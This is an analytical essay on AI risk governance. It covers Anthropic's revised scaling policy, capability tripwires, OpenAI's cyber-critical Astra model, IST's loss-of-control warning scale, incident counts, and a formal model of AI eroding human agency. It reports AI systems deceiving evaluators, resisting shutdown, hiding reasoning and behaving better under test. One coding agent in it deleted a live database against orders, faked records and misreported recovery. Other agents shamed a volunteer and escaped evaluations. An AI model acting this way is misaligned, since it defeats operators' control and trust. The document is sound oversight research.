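Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards but made fewer promises about later ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare it with the earlier policy:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment, subject to an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
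| Protection against theft by states | A future commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| New public documents | – | A Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

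The escape clause had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The commitment to pause was therefore always conditional, though many people understood it as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, defends it as fixing a design flaw. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, possibly for years, while its competitors continued. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. In his view, making models resist "jailbreaks", the tricks people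 use to get round a model's refusals, was such a goal, and it got many departments to cooperate, but securing models against the most capable states was not achievable in the time available. He also thinks that if Anthropic paused alone while the evidence was ambiguous, it would look alarmist and its competitors would take advantage.

Williams and Freund, giving their own views on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted negatively. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding the new reports. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, while a report of high risk would attract less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they conclude that it is better for the company to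 be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not honour. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company if those pose significant extra risk. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, because it must obtain an independent review only in narrow circumstances.

The pressure Karnofsky describes is a good reason to change the policy, but it does not show that weakening the response was the right change. Giving the measurement to someone else would also reduce the pressure. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do this, and Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create them. The benefits agency has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its director must suspend one-click approval when officers overrule fewer than 3 percent of recommendations, the director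 has a reason to find a few more disagreements. Having an outside team measure the overrule rate would make that harder, and a response that grows with the risk, like the capital buffer for banks, would make it less tempting.

The new reports partly replace capability thresholds with estimates of risk, including marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. A single company can reasonably consider marginal risk, since holding back a model achieves little if an equivalent one is already available. But if ten developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can call its contribution small while the total approaches ten points. Gradual delegation to AI can escape notice in the same way. As a check, Version 3.0 requires Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company to approve any report that relies partly on marginal risk to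 justify going ahead.

### Thresholds that passed without a response

AI systems have already crossed many thresholds that once seemed important. They have passed professional examinations and nearly matched experts on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years. On one test covering 57 subjects, leading models' scores rose from about 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023, when human experts scored about 90. No single milestone changed policy much. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) therefore advise caution about treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are crossed, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

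Sarma and colleagues still want triggers, but mainly to prompt reassessment. For example, if AI systems were doing more than half of AI research, planners would have to reconsider any plan that assumed slow progress. This commitment is weaker than Anthropic's original one but easier to keep.

The lack of response when AI systems passed professional examinations is weaker evidence against tripwires than it first appears, because almost nobody had promised to act when that happened. ASL-3 is a better test because Anthropic had committed in advance to respond at that threshold, and it did.

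Some critics of AI developers draw the opposite conclusion from the same history and call for "retroactive" if-then commitments, based on the thresholds a careful person would have set in 2020. They suggest that such a person would have seen an obvious reason to halt development if an AI model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, at least in some form. The critics conclude that developers should stop now and agree on safeguards, as they would have promised to do in 2020. They add that a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if people disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

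The retroactive argument is right that people get used to each new capability and raise the threshold. A fixed baseline guards against this, just as it reveals credit growth that is too steady to stand out from its own trend. But nobody can be sure what people would have promised in 2020, and someone choosing thresholds now can pick ones that AI has already crossed. Some old thresholds were also poor measures of danger. A model that passes a law exam may be harmless, and a commitment to halt development at that point would have caused a false alarm.

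Recording the reason for each threshold would help to settle such disputes. If the benefits agency records that it chose 3 percent because well-run offices have never gone below 5, a later director who wants to lower the figure must show that this reason no longer holds, whereas without the record the director could simply say that circumstances have changed.

### A clearer threshold in cybersecurity

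In 2026 a model reached a threshold, and the evidence was much less ambiguous than before. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

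On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which the company had given to no earlier model, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

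The outside evidence was mixed at first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39 percent of the company's "hard" hacking challenges, up from 17 percent for OpenAI's previous model, but none in the most difficult category.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a clearer result on 1 December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor broke in on every completed run, while the older OpenAI model never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI believes the results support the "Critical" rating for both models. The safeguards were off, so the test shows what the models can do rather than what the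 public could get from them. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the test.

Capability thresholds can therefore avoid Anthropic's zone of ambiguity in some cases. The ambiguity seems to depend largely on how closely and quickly evaluators can imitate the dangerous act. In a simulated network, a model can safely attempt something close to that act, and evaluators can see whether it succeeded. AISI tested the newer model in four days, while a comparable test in biology needs people to spend months in a laboratory working with harmless substitutes.

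Even so, AISI published its result almost four months after OpenAI's first announcement and about two weeks after the newer model's launch. A developer that had waited for evidence that clear would have responded too late. OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule the capability out, and Anthropic had done much the same with ASL-3. Both tripwires worked because the companies acted while the evidence was still ambiguous, as Copple recommends for military plans.

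OpenAI had another reason for caution besides the tripwire. AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had earlier broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Some of the delay would probably have happened without any threshold. The delay was also partial and short. In 2024 Karnofsky had described OpenAI's "Critical" level as triggering a pause in further development. However, the rule applied to a model's rating after safeguards, so better safeguards could end the pause.

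Choosing the right thresholds years ahead is difficult too. Karnofsky thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was weaker than the case for some of the others. Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations from its policy in version 3.0, less than six months before OpenAI's announcement. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have done so because it thought cyber operations were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. That view could still turn out to be right, since a model can cross a capability threshold without causing a catastrophe. Tests can also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building its network, which its chief executive had expected to "hold for a lot longer".

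### Influence can grow without a new capability

All these tests examine a model, but gradual AI influence also depends on the institution that uses it. The system that drafted letters for the benefits agency in its first year may already have been able to rank claims and recommend decisions, tasks that managers gave it only later. A capability test might have given it the same score in the first and third years, even though it went from having little influence to settling most claims.

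RAND's own report is a small example. It states that large language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Testing those models would show how well they write. Finding out how much they influenced RAND's conclusions would require looking at what the researchers changed and which errors they would have caught.

Gradual influence also fits Karnofsky's criteria badly. The threat is plausible, and the safeguards are hard because they mean giving up something useful. But the damage is difficult to price, and no limit eval run on a model alone could show whether an institution still makes its own decisions. Persuasion is the closest of the six capabilities to gradual influence, but the proposed test measures how cheaply a model can change people's minds, not how much an institution has come to depend on the model.

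Sarma and colleagues distinguish between demonstrating an AI capability, deploying it, and the social changes that follow. These stages can be far apart in time. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The researchers evidently expected use to lag well behind ability, although other forecasts give much earlier dates and the wording of the questions affects the answers.

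RAND recommends that security measures respond to capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Policies on jobs can respond to observed effects, such as layoffs and falling wages. AI influence over an institution is mainly like the jobs case, so its indicators should measure what happens in the office. But waiting for effects is safe only if the response is ready. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, and the benefits agency would face a similar delay in training new claims officers.

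One defense of capability tests is that capability limits what an institution can delegate, but it limits only what the institution can delegate well. An agency is unlikely to leave decisions for long to a system that cannot understand a medical report, because the errors would lead to complaints, appeals and bad publicity. But managers can follow a crude scoring formula for years if the people it harms have little power to object.

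Even an imperfect limit can provide lead time, because evaluators can test a model before anyone deploys it. The benefits agency could adopt its own if-then commitment: if a system can decide claims from the full file as accurately as a trained officer, the agency will test how well its officers catch planted errors before giving the system any new task. The capability result would mean that officers could stop deciding claims themselves without causing an obvious rise in errors, though it would not be evidence that they had stopped. Complaints and appeals are least useful as a warning at that point.

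## An intelligence-style warning scale for loss of control of AI

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a scheme that applies military warning methods to AI. The scheme, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, draws on four closed meetings of AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. The scheme concerns what people have observed models doing, unlike capability thresholds, which concern what a model could do.

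The scheme has seven indicators:

- scheming: secretly pursuing unwanted goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings
- deception: systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission
- self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, data or human help that the operator has not allowed
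- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations
- model and behaviour drift: gradually becoming less safe over repeated use and updates.

IST keeps Grabo's distinction between indicators (here, behaviours to watch for) and indications (documented cases), but it counts both laboratory experiments and incidents in real use as indications. In military terms, a laboratory finding is closer to evidence of capability than of preparation.

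The paper groups its evidence under eleven headings, and most of it comes from experiments. Models have misled evaluators, resisted shutdown, hidden their reasoning, and behaved better when they seemed to recognise a test. The clearest case from real use happened in 2025, when an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored.

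Some of the other evidence is weaker. The paper cites a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of AI-generated code files, and treats these flaws as goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers write insecure code too, so without a comparison the figure is poor evidence that anyone is losing control of AI.

### The levels and the present

The scale runs from 0 to 5:

| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
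| 0, baseline | Nobody has observed any of the behaviours in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | People have observed them only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | There are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern; two or more indicators appear together; or once-sporadic behaviours become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
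| 4, severe | Incidents are widespread in real use; three or more indicators appear in one case; there is strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has successfully pursued misaligned goals, with effects spreading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

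The paper takes no formal position on the present level, which it treats as beyond its scope. The deleted database shows how hard it would be to determine the level using the paper's rules. The paper classifies that incident as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, which are three separate indicators, and the incident also involved concealment and measurable harm. If meeting any one of the conditions for Level 4 is sufficient, this incident was enough to reach it. If all the conditions must be met, the incident does not qualify because it was not widespread, and it would count as Level 3, for which two indicators appearing together are enough.

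In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma gives a different test, which separates Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. The company contained the database incident quickly, so it falls below Level 4 on this test. Level 3 seems to describe late 2026 best, because monitors have since documented hundreds of incidents in real use, with recurring patterns.

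### A well-behaved system at Level 0

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social life, the economy and decision-making. Yet all seven of their indicators describe how models behave, and none covers what happens to the people and institutions that use them.

Suppose the benefits agency applies the scale to its own system in its sixth year of use. The system decides claims accurately, explains its reasons honestly, reports its own errors and stays within its permissions. It shuts down at once when engineers switch it off for maintenance. A manager approved every task it performs. But the officers who could decide a claim unaided have retired, and the agency has stopped training replacements. It receives 9,000 claims a week, and its remaining staff could decide about 200. The system would obey an order to shut down permanently,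 but the agency can no longer give that order without leaving most claims undecided. The agency still scores 0, as it did in the first year, because nobody has observed any of the seven behaviours in the system.

This situation does not meet IST's definition of loss of control, because the system never departed from its authorised limits. IST does discuss the idea, though, citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It also distinguishes losing control *of* a system from losing control *to* it, using the Soviet Union as an example. Citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the Communist Party, and the political system later developed behaviour that nobody fully controlled. IST's indicators cover only losing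 control *of* AI.

Dependence on an AI system matters even if obedient systems are not dangerous and the scale is meant only for systems that misbehave, because it determines whether people can recover. Suppose the systems at two agencies begin to mislead staff in the same way, but only one agency has trained officers who can take over the next morning. Only that agency can reverse its situation, and reversibility is supposed to separate Level 3 from Level 4. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a rival framework that grades loss of control by severity and also examines how society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" to it. IST's scale would benefit from a similar measure for each institution.

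The closest match to the agency's problem comes from work on open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which includes interviews with 14 specialists, describes a threat it calls "institutional compromise", in which an AI system with legitimate access gradually exceeds its intended role while the institution adapts its procedures to the system's outputs. This requires no new AI capability and may never produce a distinct incident to investigate. As the system proves useful, its operators check it less, lose track of what it has done and hand over authority they never meant to give. The paper therefore recommends monitoring how people respond to an AI system as well as what the system does.

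Some of this leaves public traces, such as purchases concentrated among fewer suppliers, contract changes that widen a system's scope, and official statements that move from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven". An outsider might notice that the benefits agency had amended its contract twice, first to add claim ranking and then recommendations. Procurement and budget records often go back decades, so they can also provide a baseline from before the system arrived.

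These records are easy to collect, but Bollinger and colleagues rate their value for detection as only medium. An outsider cannot see whether officers still think about the recommendations they approve. Bollinger and colleagues also give the highest priority to three methods that focus on AI systems: collecting transcripts that users share, looking for unexpected network connections, and comparing what a system reports with what it does. Their main example of institutional compromise is a military supply system that departs from its commanders' intentions, so it misbehaves more than the system at the benefits agency. They describe their framework as exploratory because there has been no confirmed loss of control to test it on.

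### Indicators that have already appeared

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state that all seven indicators have already appeared. This supports their argument that the risk is real, but it makes the mere presence of an indicator less useful as a warning. The answer to whether an AI model has ever deceived a person is now yes whether or not a loss of control is coming, so its diagnostic value is 1. Grabo's question about how rare a sign is in peacetime applies here too, and answering it requires a rate. An agency would learn something if its system misled staff in 5 percent of audited tasks when similar systems did so in 0.5 percent.

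The levels partly solve this problem, because they also depend on where a behaviour appears, whether it forms a pattern, and how many indicators appear together. But counting indicators works poorly when they overlap. An AI agent that hides a mistake to avoid correction is deceiving its operator and preserving itself, and may also be scheming. Suppose each of these indicators is three times as likely in a dangerous system as in a safe one. If they were independent, seeing all three would multiply the odds of danger by 27. If all three describe the same act, the odds should only triple.

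The lower levels depend on how hard researchers look. Several findings about the same indicator are enough for Level 2, so more research funding could raise the level even if the models stayed the same. The level could also be too low if models recognise tests and behave better during them. The paper accepts that static tests will not be enough for future systems and calls for continuous monitoring after deployment. Verma (2026) has since argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has not kept pace with AI capabilities. AI agents had broken out of evaluations and reached real systems that summer, and developers had quickly tightened security.

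### What a count of incidents measures

Levels 2 to 4 depend heavily on whether incidents are isolated, multiple or widespread. The number that monitors see is the product of three things:

reported incidents = tasks given to AI × incidents per task × share of incidents reported

If AI use grows tenfold, models become half as likely to misbehave on each task, and users become twice as likely to report misbehavior, the number of reported incidents still rises tenfold. The world could reach Level 4 even as each system became safer. The count would matter to an emergency service, because total harm might be growing, but it would not show that models were becoming harder to control.

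The best available count illustrates the problem. It comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which looks for evidence in conversations with AI that users post online. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and a possible problem and included an image or a link to a shared chat. An AI model narrowed these to 183,420, and a second model scored them out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Removing duplicates and experiments left 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

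The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month, starting on 12 October 2025, to 319 in the last, ending on 12 March 2026. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. Growing discussion of AI problems therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. These comparisons do not rule out growing use as the explanation, because nobody counted the tasks AI agents performed. If that number also rose 4.9-fold, and users reported the same share of incidents, the rate of incidents per task did not change.

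The total also depends on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used software library. The agent's owner had not instructed it to do this.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but investigators can use a cluster of them to decide where to look. It is reasonable to use the Observatory's data in this way, but using it to set a global warning level would be much harder to justify.

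The choice of baseline also matters. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. But the Observatory had counted 319 in the month ending in mid-March. If its method stayed the same, June was unusually quiet and July was close to the earlier peak.

### The case for a shared scale

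Even a crude scale could help officials and developers agree on what they are seeing. IST ran two crisis exercises and concluded that policymakers knew much less than developers about loss of control. Verma points out that policymakers need to ask the right questions, not understand the technical details, and that they already know indications and warning as a framework. The scale's levels are modeled on Britain's terrorism threat levels and the American DEFCON scale of military readiness, among others. If a developer calls an incident a glitch and an official calls it a crisis, the scale gives them a specific question to settle, such as whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

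This is a good reason to have a scale, and it makes the ambiguity of the Level 4 rule more serious. Officials and developers could disagree about the word "widespread" much as Copple's military planners did about "unambiguous warning". IST could easily test its wording by asking officials and developers to rate a dozen past incidents separately and comparing their answers. When the Observatory tested its own scoring this way, two experts rated 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

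Each level also needs a corresponding response. IST has left practical measures to later publications, so an official who learns that the world has moved from Level 2 to Level 3 does not yet know what to do differently.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, suggests how to give such levels a firmer basis. More than 20 experts helped to identify and rank its priorities, and "implications analysis", which links AI capabilities to their effects on society, ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness. The agenda gives the example of the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, in which a leaked hacking capability caused disruption around the world. This happened partly because of how Britain's National Health Service ran its computers, how far Bitcoin had developed and what North Korea wanted. An assessment of the leaked capability alone would have missed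 all of these factors.

Gekker and colleagues propose first building a consistent record of past cyber operations, then using it to model how capabilities lead to outcomes. They would develop warning frameworks at that second stage, then use the models to help set policy thresholds. IST wrote its levels without such a record. If someone logged each AI incident along with how widely the system was used, how easily people recovered and what happened next, IST could check whether Level 3 tends to lead to anything worse. This part of the agenda covers only AI-enabled hacking, so researchers would have to build a separate record for institutions that come to depend on AI.

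## A formal model of who can decide without AI

In the benefits agency's sixth year, its obedient AI system scored 0 on IST's scale, because the scale does not measure whether people could still act without the system. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux of RAND (2026), proposes a way to measure this. It examines which groups of people could settle a decision among themselves and how AI changes those groups. It defines human agency as people's capacity to shape collective outcomes.

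The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a group that determines the decision whenever all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. The members don't have to plan together or know one another. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

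On a five-seat board with majority rule, any three or more members form a decisive coalition. There are 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and 1 group of five, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. The 10 groups of three are the minimal ones.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

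- human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in the decision, for example because an office automates a step that officials used to take
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power and become part of the groups that decide
- AI agenda control: AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

### A board that takes AI advice

If one member of the board starts to follow an AI system's advice without exception, the voting rule stays the same and five people still attend, but only four of them judge for themselves. There are 4 ways to choose three of those four and 1 way to choose all of them, so 5 of the 16 winning coalitions consist only of independent members. That number falls to 1 if two members follow the AI system in this way, and to 0 if three do.

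If these members all use the same AI, it makes sense to count them as one participant with several votes. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a formal framework for automated systems, has a similar rule, under which duplicating a component within one "trust domain" adds no independent members to a coalition. On that basis, the board changes as follows:

| Seats that follow the AI | Winning coalitions of independent people only | Smallest groups that can win | Chance that the AI's advice decides the vote |
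|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | Any three members | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | Any three seats | 37.5% |
| 2 | 1 | The AI and one independent member, or all three independent members | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | The AI alone | 100% |

The last column is a measure of AI influence, and assumes that each independent member is equally likely to vote either way.

The AI's first seat removes 11 of the 16 all-human winning coalitions, but the AI then has no more power than any one member of an ordinary five-seat board, who also has a 37.5 percent chance of deciding the vote. The third seat removes only one coalition, but it is the last one in which people could win without the AI. An alarm based on the share of the original 16 coalitions lost with each seat would therefore respond most to the first seat and least to the third. It would be better to track how close the count is to zero.

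Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas, such as military applications and critical infrastructure. When two seats follow the AI, every winning coalition still includes an independent person, which would satisfy a rule requiring a human in each coalition. But the independent members can win without the AI only if all three agree. The rule gives people a veto, which does little to help them remove an AI system that is already running. To be able to remove it, they need at least one winning coalition that consists only of people.

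### The end state

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A five-member board that decides by majority is ordinarily far from this state. One majority might be members 1, 2 and 3, and another might be members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3, the only person in both, cannot win alone. Once three seats follow the same AI, the AI can decide alone, and every winning coalition includes at least one seat that follows it. Social choice theorists have long studied voting rules with one such ruling group, which they call oligarchies. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) notes that, in that literature, each member of the group can block a collective preference.

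An institution can reach this end state without AI. A five-person board that requires unanimity has a single minimal coalition, the whole board, and every member has a veto. An institution ruled by a human dictator also has a single minimal coalition, consisting of the dictator alone. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore worrying only in combination with who belongs to them.

The mathematics alone does not make the end state permanent, since a board can usually change its rules. Boudreaux gives practical reasons why it might last in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): the AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be costly and complex. An evaluator could investigate the loss of skills and the cost of removal today, before any institution reaches the end state.

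### Choosing the options instead of the votes

Agenda control can change the outcome without changing any of the seats. Suppose the benefits agency has a five-member board that must deal with the backlog of claims. It could hire more officers, simplify the rules, or give the AI system more tasks. All five members think for themselves, and they rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
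|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Hire | Simplify | More AI |
| Two | Simplify | More AI | Hire |
| One | More AI | Hire | Simplify |

Hiring beats simplifying by 3 votes to 2, simplifying beats more AI by 4 to 1, and more AI beats hiring by 3 to 2, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. This is a five-person version of the paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates the paradox with three voters.

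Suppose an AI system now prepares the agenda and puts only two of the three options to the board. If it omits the option of giving the AI more tasks, the board hires officers. If it omits hiring, the board simplifies the rules. If it omits simplifying the rules, the board gives the AI more tasks, although four of the five members would have preferred to simplify the rules. In each case, all 16 winning coalitions still consist of independent people, and the minutes record a free vote.

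The power to set the agenda can extend well beyond three options. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) cites a theorem by Richard McKelvey about votes on options that differ along scales such as cost and speed. The theorem implies that someone who controls the agenda can almost always arrange it to get any outcome they want. Real boards are harder to steer, because members can propose amendments, notice a pattern, or refuse to vote until they have seen more options.

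These defences depend on members knowing that something is missing. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people never learn about the options an AI has excluded. Agenda control can also work without a voting paradox. If the AI leaves out an option that all five members would have preferred, the board will choose something worse, and may do so unanimously.

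The board could check for this by having staff prepare the options without AI for a random sample of decisions. If the board often chooses something that was missing from the AI's shortlist, the shortlist has been affecting outcomes. The same approach would work for the claim ranking that the benefits agency introduced in its second year. An inspector could move some claims from the bottom of the list to the top and see whether more of them succeed when an officer reads them properly.

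### Deciding who counts as independent

To count coalitions, an analyst has to know who the members are, what decision rule they use, and which options they are choosing between. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's framework for social choice theory, the people and the alternatives are fixed from the start. Disenfranchisement changes the people and agenda control changes the alternatives, so an analyst using such a framework has to compare snapshots of the institution at different times. The board example also required knowing which seats follow the AI, which is the hardest thing to find out in a real institution.

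A board with a written voting rule is also unusually easy to describe. At the benefits agency, one officer can decide a claim, but a manager sets how long the officer has, and a tribunal can reverse the decision. The minister's adviser, who has no vote, may have more effect on the budget than the whole board. A junior member may always vote with the chair out of caution. A count of formal seats leaves out all this informal influence, whether it comes from people or from AI. Boudreaux includes AI systems that "effectively become members of the deciding groups". This is more realistic than counting only formal votes, but somebody has to judge when an adviser has become a member.

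Asking people whether they can decide without AI is unlikely to settle the question. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent. Each specialist made four decisions about the analysis and then recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of these five choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists did not know about the coin flips.

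On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, its randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. An observer who watched only the final choice would have missed most of the agent's influence. The same would be true of someone who watched only the board's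 choice from a shortlist the AI had written.

These results show that the simple coalition count can miss AI influence over the board. If all five members went with the same AI's preference 86 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority would do so about 98 percent of the time. Because no member would always follow the AI, the count of all-human coalitions would stay at 16 even though the AI settled nearly every vote. The trial's figure may well be too high for a real board. The specialists had little reason to resist the AI's preference because both of their options were defensible, and board members can argue with one another.

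Still, the trial suggests a better way to classify seats than asking people how independent they feel. The agency could give officers practice files on which two decisions are defensible and randomly vary which one the system recommends. The difference in their decisions would measure the system's influence directly, even where there is no correct answer and so no error to plant. The test would also give each seat a rate that the agency could track from year to year, instead of a yes-or-no label.

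Boudreaux suggests some trends that are easier to track: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks fall within the AI's authority. The agency could get the last two from its staffing records and software permissions. These trends would not show who decides, but a drop in decision time from thirty minutes per file to five would be a good reason to run the more demanding test. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

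### Testing whether people could take over again

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations and governments track the human make-up of decisive coalitions over time. They also recommend that organisations benchmark reversibility by assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. To be able to restore it, an organisation needs to keep people with the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge of how to do the work, and working procedures for group decisions.

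One serious objection is that an organisation can only find out whether it can still do something by trying. A plan for running the benefits agency by hand might look convincing for years after it stops being realistic. If the agency first tries the plan during a crisis, the result will come too late to help.

The objection holds for paper assessments, but it is also a reason to try early and often, while failure would do little harm. However, a small trial can succeed where a full one would fail. In the sixth year, the agency's remaining staff could decide only about 200 of its 9,000 weekly claims. If the agency switched the system off for 2 percent of claims, or 180 a week, the staff could decide them all and the trial would look like a success.

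A trial should therefore measure capacity instead of reporting a pass or a fail. If 10 officers decided the 200 claims, at 20 each, the agency would need 450 officers to handle all 9,000. It would be 440 short, and if it can train 100 a year, it would need more than four years to recover. The agency can learn this without stopping anyone's payments. Occasionally running a whole office without the system for a fortnight would still be worthwhile, because it could reveal problems that the calculation would miss, such as only the AI being able to search the old records or no manager remembering how to assign files.

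The office should not be able to choose the trial dates, because it may postpone its hardest claims and bring back retired staff. An outside team should decide some of the same claims again, because a trial that measured only speed would reward officers for approving everything.

Short trials can also make people look less capable than they are. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of working with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never used it. People are unlikely to forget arithmetic in ten minutes, and Liu and colleagues think that AI leads them to expect immediate answers, so they persist less when working alone. If something similar happens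 to claims officers, their first day without the system may be their worst, so the agency should check whether they improve over the following days before concluding that they have lost the skill. The experiments tested individuals on short tasks, so they cannot show how a whole organisation would recover.

Staff who have the skills to work without the AI also need the authority to do so. On the five-seat board, some members may take the AI's advice even when voting on whether to stop using it. If two members follow its advice, the three independent members can still end its use by a simple majority, provided they all agree. But if changing the board's procedures takes four votes, their three are not enough, so people could lose the power to remove the AI while still having enough votes to make ordinary decisions without it. An evaluator should therefore count the all-human coalitions that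 can withdraw the system as well as those that can make ordinary decisions.

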